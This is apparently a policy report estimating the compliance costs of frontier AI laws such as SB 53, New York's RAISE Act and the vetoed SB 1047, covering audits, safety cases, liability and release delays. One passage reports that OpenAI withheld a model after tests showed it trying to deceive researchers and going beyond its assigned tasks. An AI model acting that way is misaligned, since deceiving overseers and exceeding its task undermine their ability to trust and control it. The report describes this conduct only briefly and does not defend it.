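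At $100.61 an hour, compliance would cost about $108,000 to $283,000 in the first year. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.02 to 0.06 percent of annual revenue. Later years would cost about $28,000 to $161,000.

The wage is probably too low for this kind of work, but correcting it still leaves the cost a small share of revenue. The outside evaluators in The Future Society's memo charge $3,000 a day, or $375 an hour for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the 2,810 hours would cost just over $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue.

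The three estimates below cover different duties, so the differences between them don't show which is most accurate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per company | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The Future Society | One 10^26 model under draft Article 28b | about $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| Federal Register | A year of quarterly reports, if 15 companies report | about $33,500 | 0.007% |
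| Rinehart, first year | RAISE Act before amendment | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.02–0.06% |
| Rinehart, later years | RAISE Act before amendment | $28,000–$161,000 | 0.006–0.03% |

A language model can produce a useful list of a bill's duties in seconds, but its estimates of the hours needed to meet them are much less reliable. One such estimate, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, is public in full. It was written by Anthropic's Claude and is labelled as unverified. Its totals, 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for later years, are close to the top of Rinehart's ranges, so it is probably one of the estimates he used. It divides the work into eight parts, including 400 to 600 hours for writing the safety protocol and 300 to 400 for dealing with auditors.

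The eight parts add up to between 1,900 and 2,600 hours for the first year, 200 fewer than the total the answer gives, and to between 800 and 1,115 hours for later years, about a third less than the stated 1,200 to 1,600. If this was the source of Rinehart's upper figure for later years, that figure is based on an addition error. The analysis also includes annual audits, which the final version of New York's law does not require, and it counts the time staff spend on the auditors but not the auditors' fees.

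Rinehart takes the wide range of answers as a sign that the RAISE Act's effects are unpredictable, but it could just as easily mean that the answers were guesses. A few months earlier, he had asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about the Commerce Department's rule, which only required companies to answer questions. Their first-year compliance estimates were 280, 1,140 and 380 hours. The highest was about four times the lowest, compared with only 2.6 times for the much more complicated RAISE Act. If the range reflected how unpredictable a law's effects are, it should have been wider for the RAISE Act.

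The models' answers also don't support Rinehart's conclusion that official figures are systematically too low. On the Commerce rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official 333 hours and Grok's was only slightly above. Rinehart acknowledges the method's limits, calling all such estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a gut check. Newer models would probably add up their own numbers correctly, but they would still lack information about how much of the work a particular developer already does, and the added cost depends mostly on that.

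This method's estimates vary even more for laws that cover many kinds of business. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four language models to estimate what a much broader bill would cost the whole economy over ten years, and the results ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars.

### Laws without an estimate, and Congress's $214 million line

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53, the European code of practice or the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. For the first two, the best evidence is what companies have done. When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others signed the European code in 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors argued in the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that this disproved claims that such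 duties were unworkable. Signing does show that these companies could bear the cost, but not that the cost was small, since a company may pay a good deal to stay on good terms with European regulators.

The FRONTIER Act would be more expensive to comply with than SB 53 because it includes independent audits. It would also require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026, which probably explains why it has no official cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO, 2026), but not of bills still pending in committee.

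If the committee approves the bill, CBO will mainly estimate its effect on the federal budget. It will also review the bill's private-sector mandates, which are the duties it places on companies or individuals. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO must state whether the total cost of those duties would exceed a threshold in any year. The threshold rises with inflation and was $214 million in 2026. It only governs reporting, so Congress can still pass a bill that exceeds it.

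CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost of a bill that would restrict business with foreign companies that copy American AI models. It counts the income that people in the United States would lose as a cost, and concludes that the total would be well below $214 million because few people would be affected.

A frontier safety bill covering eight developers, the upper end of Brookings' count for SB 53, would reach the threshold only if it cost each of them almost $27 million a year. At Rinehart's highest first-year figure, the bill would have to cover more than 750 developers. So if CBO counted only the kinds of cost in the three estimates above, almost any frontier bill would fall well below the threshold. The result could be very different for an approval rule, because CBO also counts lost income, and a company with $10 billion in annual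 revenue takes in about $27 million a day.

Calling a bill "under threshold" gives only a rough idea of its cost. The label would cover both a bill that costs eight developers $1 million each and one that costs them $20 million each, although the second would matter much more to a company with revenue near the $500 million cutoff.

### How accurate are forecasts of regulatory cost?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of the government's largest paperwork estimates, 50 from each of four agencies. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) reports that 76 of them didn't convert hours into dollars, and that the White House budget office approved all 76 even though it requires the conversion. Agencies that did calculate a dollar cost often left out employee benefits such as insurance contributions.

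GAO also found arithmetic errors. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Where agencies had no data, they relied on their staff's judgment and seldom checked it with the people who fill in the forms. Agencies consulted the public beyond the usual official notice in 113 cases, but only six of those consultations concerned the hours.

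The Commerce Department's AI rule had the first of these faults, although the department was not one of the four agencies, and it may well have been more prone to the others. Tax officials can ask millions of people how long last year's return took, but almost no company had ever filled in a government survey about frontier models. The only precedent was a survey the department itself sent out in January 2024.

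GAO checked how agencies made their estimates, while other researchers have compared estimates with what companies actually spent. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later calculations of the real cost for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, mostly American. They called a forecast accurate if the real cost was within 25 percent of it or within the forecast's own margin of error. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of six.

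This result, which supporters of regulation like to cite, needs some care. Forecasts of total cost were often too high because the rules achieved less than planned. If some factories ignore a pollution rule, the industry spends less than forecast, but the air is also dirtier than forecast. Harrington and his colleagues counted such cases as overestimates. Per unit of pollution removed, they found that federal environmental and workplace regulators had overestimated costs about as often as they had underestimated them. Only rules that worked through prices, such as tradable pollution permits, regularly cost less per unit than expected.

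They gave several reasons for the overestimates. Companies found cheaper ways to comply that nobody had foreseen. Some rules became milder after the regulator estimated their cost, as the RAISE Act did after Rinehart's estimate. Some agencies deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost. Companies also complain when an official figure is too low, but have no reason to point out when one is too high.

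Later work is less certain that regulators overestimate compliance costs. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They describe the older evidence of overestimation as "largely suggestive" because it comes from a small, overlapping set of rules and often relies on rough measures of real costs. Few of the 28 studies could establish a rule's total cost. Together, they showed that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

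That last finding is probably the most relevant to AI. Every estimate above assumes a particular way of complying, such as five people working for three months or a lawyer writing a protocol. Developers may find cheaper ways, and they are unusually well placed to do so because they make tools that can do some of the work. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, argues that progress in AI will cut the cost of certain compliance tasks. If so, the hours estimated in 2025 for drafting and record-keeping may already be too high. The argument is weaker for negotiating with a regulator or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because a company will still want senior people to take responsibility for those tasks.

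Cost estimates could also be too low. Forecasts of environmental costs usually leave out disrupted production and managers' time, and researchers disagree about how large these hidden costs are. Harrington and colleagues mention one study of the steel industry in which total costs rose by up to $12 for every dollar that companies reported spending on pollution control. Another study, covering 11 industries, found a rise of only 80 cents, which suggests that companies saved some money elsewhere. The steel multiplier is useful as a stress test, though steel is a poor guide to software. Multiplying Rinehart's highest first-year figure by 12 gives $3.4 million, or 0.7 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million line. Doing the same with The Future Society's figure for a 10^26 model gives about $18 million, a noticeable expense for such a company at almost 4 percent of revenue.

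### Who produces the numbers

Nearly everyone who has published a figure was also arguing for or against the rules in question. The Future Society used its low percentages to recommend stricter rules than the ones negotiators were discussing. Rinehart opposed the RAISE Act, while the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, assured people that most AI companies would have to change little. The Commerce Department was defending its own rule, and the trade groups that called the department's figure too low represent companies that might have had to comply.

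In The American Prospect, the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges argued that industry lobbyists wildly overestimate the cost of proposed environmental rules. The best-known case is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide, the gas behind acid rain. Early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 per ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Harrington and colleagues thought Goodstein and Hodges had been careless about what would have happened without the rules. They left industry forecasts out of their own comparison because companies have a motive to exaggerate, but they cite a 1980 study in which both the EPA and industry tended to overestimate spending on pollution equipment, industry by somewhat more.

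Rinehart's estimate is the most informative of the three because he had reason to welcome a high number. He argued that the RAISE Act was burdensome and that its supporters played down its cost, yet his estimate came to about one full-time employee. His method is poor, but the true figure would have to be more than 17 times his highest one to reach even 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the law treats as large. The direct cost of duties such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents is therefore probably small for any large frontier developer. A company that spends heavily to defeat such a bill is probably worried about something else, such as what the law might later become.

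Better estimates should now be possible, because the companies that comply with SB 53 know how many hours they have spent on it. Any of them could settle much of the argument over compliance costs by publishing those hours by task.

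## Which obligations become expensive as rules get stricter?

The published estimates mostly cover documentation and testing, which would cost a large developer around 1 percent of revenue or less. Under stricter rules, a developer might also have to let outsiders inspect its training runs, keep foreign intelligence services out of its computers, prove that a model is safe, or wait for a regulator's permission. Some of these duties mean higher fees and salaries, but waiting is usually the largest cost.

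### Audits

Audits cost more when auditors visit more often and have more access. The Illinois auditor will come once a year to check compliance and internal controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much more intensive arrangement in which every frontier developer would host a permanent team of outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he suggested making such evaluators a legal requirement. Anthropic had already begun working with them by then.

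The Illinois law doesn't require audits until 2028 and no developer has yet paid for one under it, so any price is a guess based on day rates. At the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for each outside evaluator, a team of five working 250 days a year would cost $3.75 million. That is 0.75 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.04 percent for one with $10 billion. If a shortage of auditors tripled the rate, the larger company would still pay about 0.1 percent.

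The shortage could matter more for time than for money. Brookings counts five to eight developers under SB 53, and they would need only 25 to 40 evaluators between them. But an evaluator has to understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has missed or hidden, and the developers want to hire the same people. Amodei also proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. Licensing should keep out incompetent auditors, but it would probably shrink the supply at first. If a developer needs an auditor's signature before release, a queue for auditors would delay the model just as a queue at a regulator would.

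The cost of exposing trade secrets is harder to estimate. An evaluator with an employee's access learns how the company trains its models and what it will release next, and might work for a competitor a year later. The company can require confidentiality agreements, keep records in supervised rooms or black out sensitive passages. Each precaution takes staff time, and if the company blacks out too much, evaluators can't audit it properly.

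### Security against governments

SB 53 lets developers choose how well to protect their unreleased weights. A law that required protection against state-backed thieves would cost them far more. Criminals give up when a theft would cost them more than the weights are worth, but an intelligence agency can keep trying for years, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it is delivered. The developer would therefore have to guard against its own staff and suppliers as well as outsiders. It also couldn't keep the weights offline, because the servers that answer customers need a copy.

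Much of the expense comes from slower work. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $1 billion a year on its researchers, and tighter access rules take up 5 percent of their time. The company loses $50 million worth of research time a year, in addition to anything it spends on equipment.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could also take a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them harmfully, even if the company never built a dangerous model. A duty to protect these discoveries would affect much more of employees' daily work than a duty to protect weights, because weights are files, while discoveries are spread across many employees' notes and memories.

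Developers already want to protect their models from theft, so a law adds costs only when it requires more security than they would choose themselves. The difference could be large, because a company whose weights are stolen loses some business, but if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks, most of the damage falls on other people.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how they could work for AI. The developer sets a safety objective, argues from evidence that the model meets it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer presumes that the model is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

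This presumption is the main reason for the expense. A developer can comply with a testing rule by running the tests, but with a safety case it has to persuade somebody that the model is safe enough. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million. No developer could establish that by watching the model in use, because it would take about 30 million years without such an event to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low.

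The developer instead has to argue from what the model can do. If the model is weak, the developer can show that it fails tests of dangerous abilities. Once a model passes them, the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Westover, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case of this kind, even in theory. Buhl and colleagues also think that making one will take significant new research.

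If reviewers enforced the standard strictly, no amount of spending would get a dangerous model approved, and the rule would act as a ban until research advanced enough to meet the standard. Westover expects reviewers to accept weak arguments instead, because they would have no firm principles to apply and would face strong pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on with the reviewers' approval. The cost of complying with the rule therefore depends on how it is enforced, and could be among the highest or the lowest on the ladder.

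For models that are not yet dangerous, Buhl and colleagues divide the costs into managing risk to a high standard and documenting the results. A developer that already manages risk well pays only for the documentation, and templates can make that cheaper. Specific rules are often cheaper to comply with and give companies more legal certainty, but badly written ones can force them to pay for useless precautions. Developers also have to replace safety cases that expire. The example safety case from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, and the developer has to write a new one when that margin runs out.

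Every safety case needs its own review, which takes up a regulator's time and may delay the developer. Buhl and colleagues still consider safety cases worthwhile for the riskiest systems, partly because few companies would have to pay for them and most could afford to.

### Liability

In his November essay, Amodei says new AI laws should leave existing liability alone, so a company that obeys them would still pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a law adds little liability cost because developers already face that liability, but it could create evidence for lawsuits. For example, a court might read a safety case to decide whether the developer had been careless.

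Liability costs more if a law makes developers pay even when they were careful. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. A developer that can prove it took reasonable care would bear none of that cost under a fault-based rule but all of it under a no-fault rule.

However, a company can't pay more than it has. One worth $20 billion would go bankrupt after such a disaster, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $80 million. Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring insurance. That would turn a remote risk into an annual bill, probably a high one, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to price from.

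### Approval before training or release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval rule in detail, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before a large training run, the developer would submit its plans, its forecast of the model's abilities and its security measures, and wait for authorisation. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and decide how the developer could deploy the model.

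The cost of waiting depends on the stage. Before training, the developer has computers ready for a run it isn't yet allowed to start. If the 25,000 chips in The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4 last four years, leaving them idle for a month wastes about $6.5 million, though in practice the company could use them for something else. After training, the developer has a finished product it can't sell. It also has to start training before it knows all the requirements for release, so it could pay for a full run and end up with a model that never qualifies.

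Approval rules can become stricter over time, as they did for medicines in the United States. In 1937 a liquid drug containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended that to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. A developer that expects AI rules to tighten in the same way will count the costs of the later rules when it decides whether to oppose the first one.

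*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation as a success for regulatory approval, with two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than 10 million flights a year. Approval presumably deserves some of the credit. But an aircraft type can sell for decades, so a year of certification takes up little of its commercial life. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so the same delay could take up far more of its commercial life. The proposal lists keeping regulatory overhead low as one of its five main challenges.

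Amodei's version is somewhat lighter. He wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Under a blocking power, the developer may go ahead if the regulator does nothing, whereas under a full approval rule it must wait.

### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion a year and a regulator delays its release by 30 days. The delay defers about $822 million in revenue. If the company permanently loses a tenth of that because some customers go elsewhere or no longer need the product, the delay costs it about $82 million. That is 55 times The Future Society's estimate of about $1.5 million for evaluating and documenting a model of the largest size. At this rate of loss, a 13-hour delay would cost as much as the evaluation and documentation.

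The table extends the example to the FDA's two review periods, in millions of dollars.

| Delay | Revenue deferred | Lost if 2% never returns | Lost if 10% never returns | Lost if 30% never returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 822 | 16 | 82 | 247 |
| 60 days | 1,644 | 33 | 164 | 493 |
| 180 days | 4,932 | 99 | 493 | 1,479 |

The share of delayed revenue that never returns matters as much as the length of the delay, and nobody outside the company can see it. One-tenth may well be too low. If the successor's release date doesn't change, a model held back for 30 days has 30 fewer days on the market, and the company loses most of the extra revenue from that month. One-tenth could also be too high if customers mostly keep paying for the older model and upgrade later.

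The calculation leaves out several other things. Lost revenue is more than lost profit, because the company also saves the cost of serving those customers. On the other hand, the $740 million that does return arrives late, which costs about $6 million a month at an interest rate of 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that the $10 billion is all additional revenue. If half of it would come from customers switching from the company's older models, all the figures in the table halve.

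The largest omission is the harm a delay might prevent. If the review has a one in 1,200 chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, its expected benefit is about $83 million, slightly more than the company loses in the 30-day example. A legislator could reasonably accept that trade, but the company probably would not, because it pays the full cost of the delay and receives only a small part of the benefit.

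The company's loss also differs from society's, because when a customer switches to a rival, the rival gains the sale. The public loses a month's use of a better model, which could be worth much more or much less than $82 million, depending on what people would have done with it.

### Two delays that companies chose

Developers sometimes accept delays that no law requires. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

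OpenAI still had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. By November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them.

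Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve weight security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

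The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it sounds, since its existing models stayed on sale and its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished other training runs and would have paused anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, although moving 100 employees is a real expense.

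Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly as Amodei announced several other measures and a plan for legislation in the same essay.

These cases show that a large developer can survive a delay of several weeks. They are much weaker evidence about the cost of a mandatory delay, because each company chose which model to delay and when. Under an approval rule, a company would have to wait as long as the regulator needed, even if it had nothing else new to sell. Companies rarely announce that they decided against delaying a model, so the public examples are probably those where waiting cost the least or the problem was most obvious.

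The two delays also show that a rule's cost depends on what the company would have done without it. An approval rule that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra would have added almost no cost for OpenAI, which withheld the model anyway. The cost would have come from models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered ready but would have had to hold until the regulator decided.

### When every developer has to wait

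Supporters of mandatory delay reply that a company loses more by waiting alone than under a rule that also binds its rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei argued in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms would need government support because companies would find them legally difficult to arrange alone.

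In the 30-day example, suppose four-fifths of the permanently lost revenue goes to rivals and the rest is lost because customers give up on the product. A rule that delayed every rival equally would cut the company's loss from $82 million to about $16 million. Customers would then bear more of the harm from the delay, because none of them could get a better model elsewhere.

Anthropic's behaviour fits this argument. Amodei proposes a law under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build future ones. Without such a law, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. The offer is still roughly what one would expect from a company that thinks waiting alone is expensive,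 although Anthropic gives up very little by supporting a longer wait in a law that may never pass.

This kind of wait would slow a company's research while still letting it sell the model, and the effect could build up over successive models. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are similar, but both rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

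The same wait also hurts some developers more than others. A start-up with one unreleased model may run out of money in 60 days, while a company that released a model the week before the rule began would hardly notice. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a 126-day delay would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of that lead.

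## Did lighter duties explain why state laws passed after SB 1047 was vetoed?

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, contained several of the duties that make strict rules expensive, including annual audits, strong security and a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Comparing these bills is the closest thing to a test of whether lighter duties help a bill pass, but the comparison is rough because other things also changed between 2024 and 2026.

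### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to meet some duties before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly, which meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control.

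SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for much beyond training and testing. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

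The bill's central standard was reasonable care. In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with its rivals' protocols. This standard can adapt as safety research improves, but a developer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. California's attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 percent for later violations. The maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

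These fines applied only if a violation had harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol risked a court order but no fine. SB 53 allows a $1 million fine for the same failure, so the vetoed bill was more lenient on this point.

### Who fought over it, and what they said it would cost

Legislators amended SB 1047 several times, sometimes making it stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding audits from 2028, and the final bill required them from 2026. In August 2024 the bill's supporters made concessions, some suggested by Anthropic. They replaced a planned new agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a board inside an existing agency. They also stopped treating researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model as developers,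 according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

Google and Meta still objected to the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it loudly. OpenAI also opposed it, despite having earlier spoken of the need for regulation. A commentary from the time, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, complains that OpenAI made only one specific criticism and didn't offer to support the bill if legislators fixed it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and asked for a national approach instead. If the Chamber meant this literally, no concession would have won it over. The Assembly passed the bill anyway on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day.

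Senator Scott Wiener's side argued that the bill would cost responsible companies little. In a press release, his office called it a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. The office also pointed to support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers.

Opponents talked mostly about the cost to California. Encina Advisors (2024), in an analysis published by the Chamber, noted that 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list were Californian and had received 91 percent of the funding, and that they could find moving to another state attractive. The threat of relocation was probably exaggerated. SB 1047 defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of where it was based, so a company that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would presumably still have had to comply. But a governor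 might reasonably worry about companies leaving in protest or hiring elsewhere.

Neither side seems to have estimated what developers would spend. The figure that circulated, up to $10 million a year, was the Assembly staff's estimate of the cost to the state, according to California Insider's *California bill to regulate artificial intelligence heats up AI debate*. At The Future Society's prices, a developer would spend roughly $1.5 million to evaluate and document one very large model, plus $3.75 million a year for five full-time auditors. Together, these costs equal about 5 percent of the training cost of the cheapest model the bill covered, or half a percent for a $1 billion model. They exclude security and the cost of a blocked release.

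### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered, and did not give compliance cost as his reason. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

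Newsom's veto message mentions innovation twice, both times in passing, and doesn't discuss what developers would have to spend. Newsom wasn't against regulating AI in general. He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that the state might well have to act alone.

Newsom's stated objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models can't have been decisive by itself, because he later signed SB 53. That law has the same computing threshold and reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 would even have let the state adjust the threshold by regulation, whereas under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Newsom may still have thought that a law with gaps does less harm when it mainly collects information.

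His other two complaints are more consistent with his later decision to sign SB 53, which does not apply stringent standards to basic functions and followed an expert report that he commissioned. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) thanked him for the veto, saying SB 1047 would have stifled innovation. Wiener's office protested that he had criticized the bill in his veto message both for doing too little and for going too far, which is true if the message is taken literally. A governor who wanted to please the technology industry without sounding indifferent to safety might have written much the same message, so it is weak evidence of how much companies' costs influenced his decision.

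### How the later laws compare

The table compares SB 1047 with later state legislation. New York's RAISE Act has two columns because the legislature passed one version in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to another.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
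| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Time to report most incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine (first / later violation) | 10% / 30% of training compute cost | $1m / $1m | $10m / $30m | $1m / $3m | $1m / $3m |
| Full duties apply above | $100m cost of one model | $500m revenue | $100m total spending on training compute | $500m revenue | $500m revenue |
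| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 was already milder than SB 1047 when Wiener turned it into a frontier AI bill, and legislators then weakened it further. They dropped the audits, lowered the fine, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, kept companies' assessments of internal use out of public view, and excused misleading statements made in good faith. They made these changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

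The cuts won over only part of the industry. Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour unions and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless amended, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes. This was still a noticeable shift for the California Chamber, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair.

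The committee also records a 37–0 vote in the state Senate, but this does not prove that mild bills pass easily, because the senators voted before SB 53 contained most of its present duties. Wiener proposed the transparency requirements in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), after the bill had left the Senate.

#### New York

Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, legislators agreed to remove its release ban and cut its fines, but the amended act is stricter in some respects. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* analysed the version that the legislature passed, and a later edition covers the one that Hochul agreed to. The amendments added a report with each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a more detailed list of what a framework must cover. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership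 before operating a frontier model in New York, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state's financial regulator can write further rules. The law now covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the earlier version's threshold was 100.

The amendments to New York's bill probably increased the paperwork while making the bill easier to sign. They removed what could have stopped a release or led to a very large fine, and added duties that a compliance department can handle. Rinehart's estimate of roughly one full-time employee was for an early version of the bill, and the amended law could well require more hours. But large developers already have to do most of this work for California, so New York's law may add few hours.

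Accounts differ on whether New York also gave up an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the legislature passed one and that negotiators then "quietly stripped" it under industry influence. Gluck's comparison lists no audit requirement in the version that passed in June. Legislators probably removed it before the vote, in which case Hochul had no audit requirement to bargain away.

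#### Illinois

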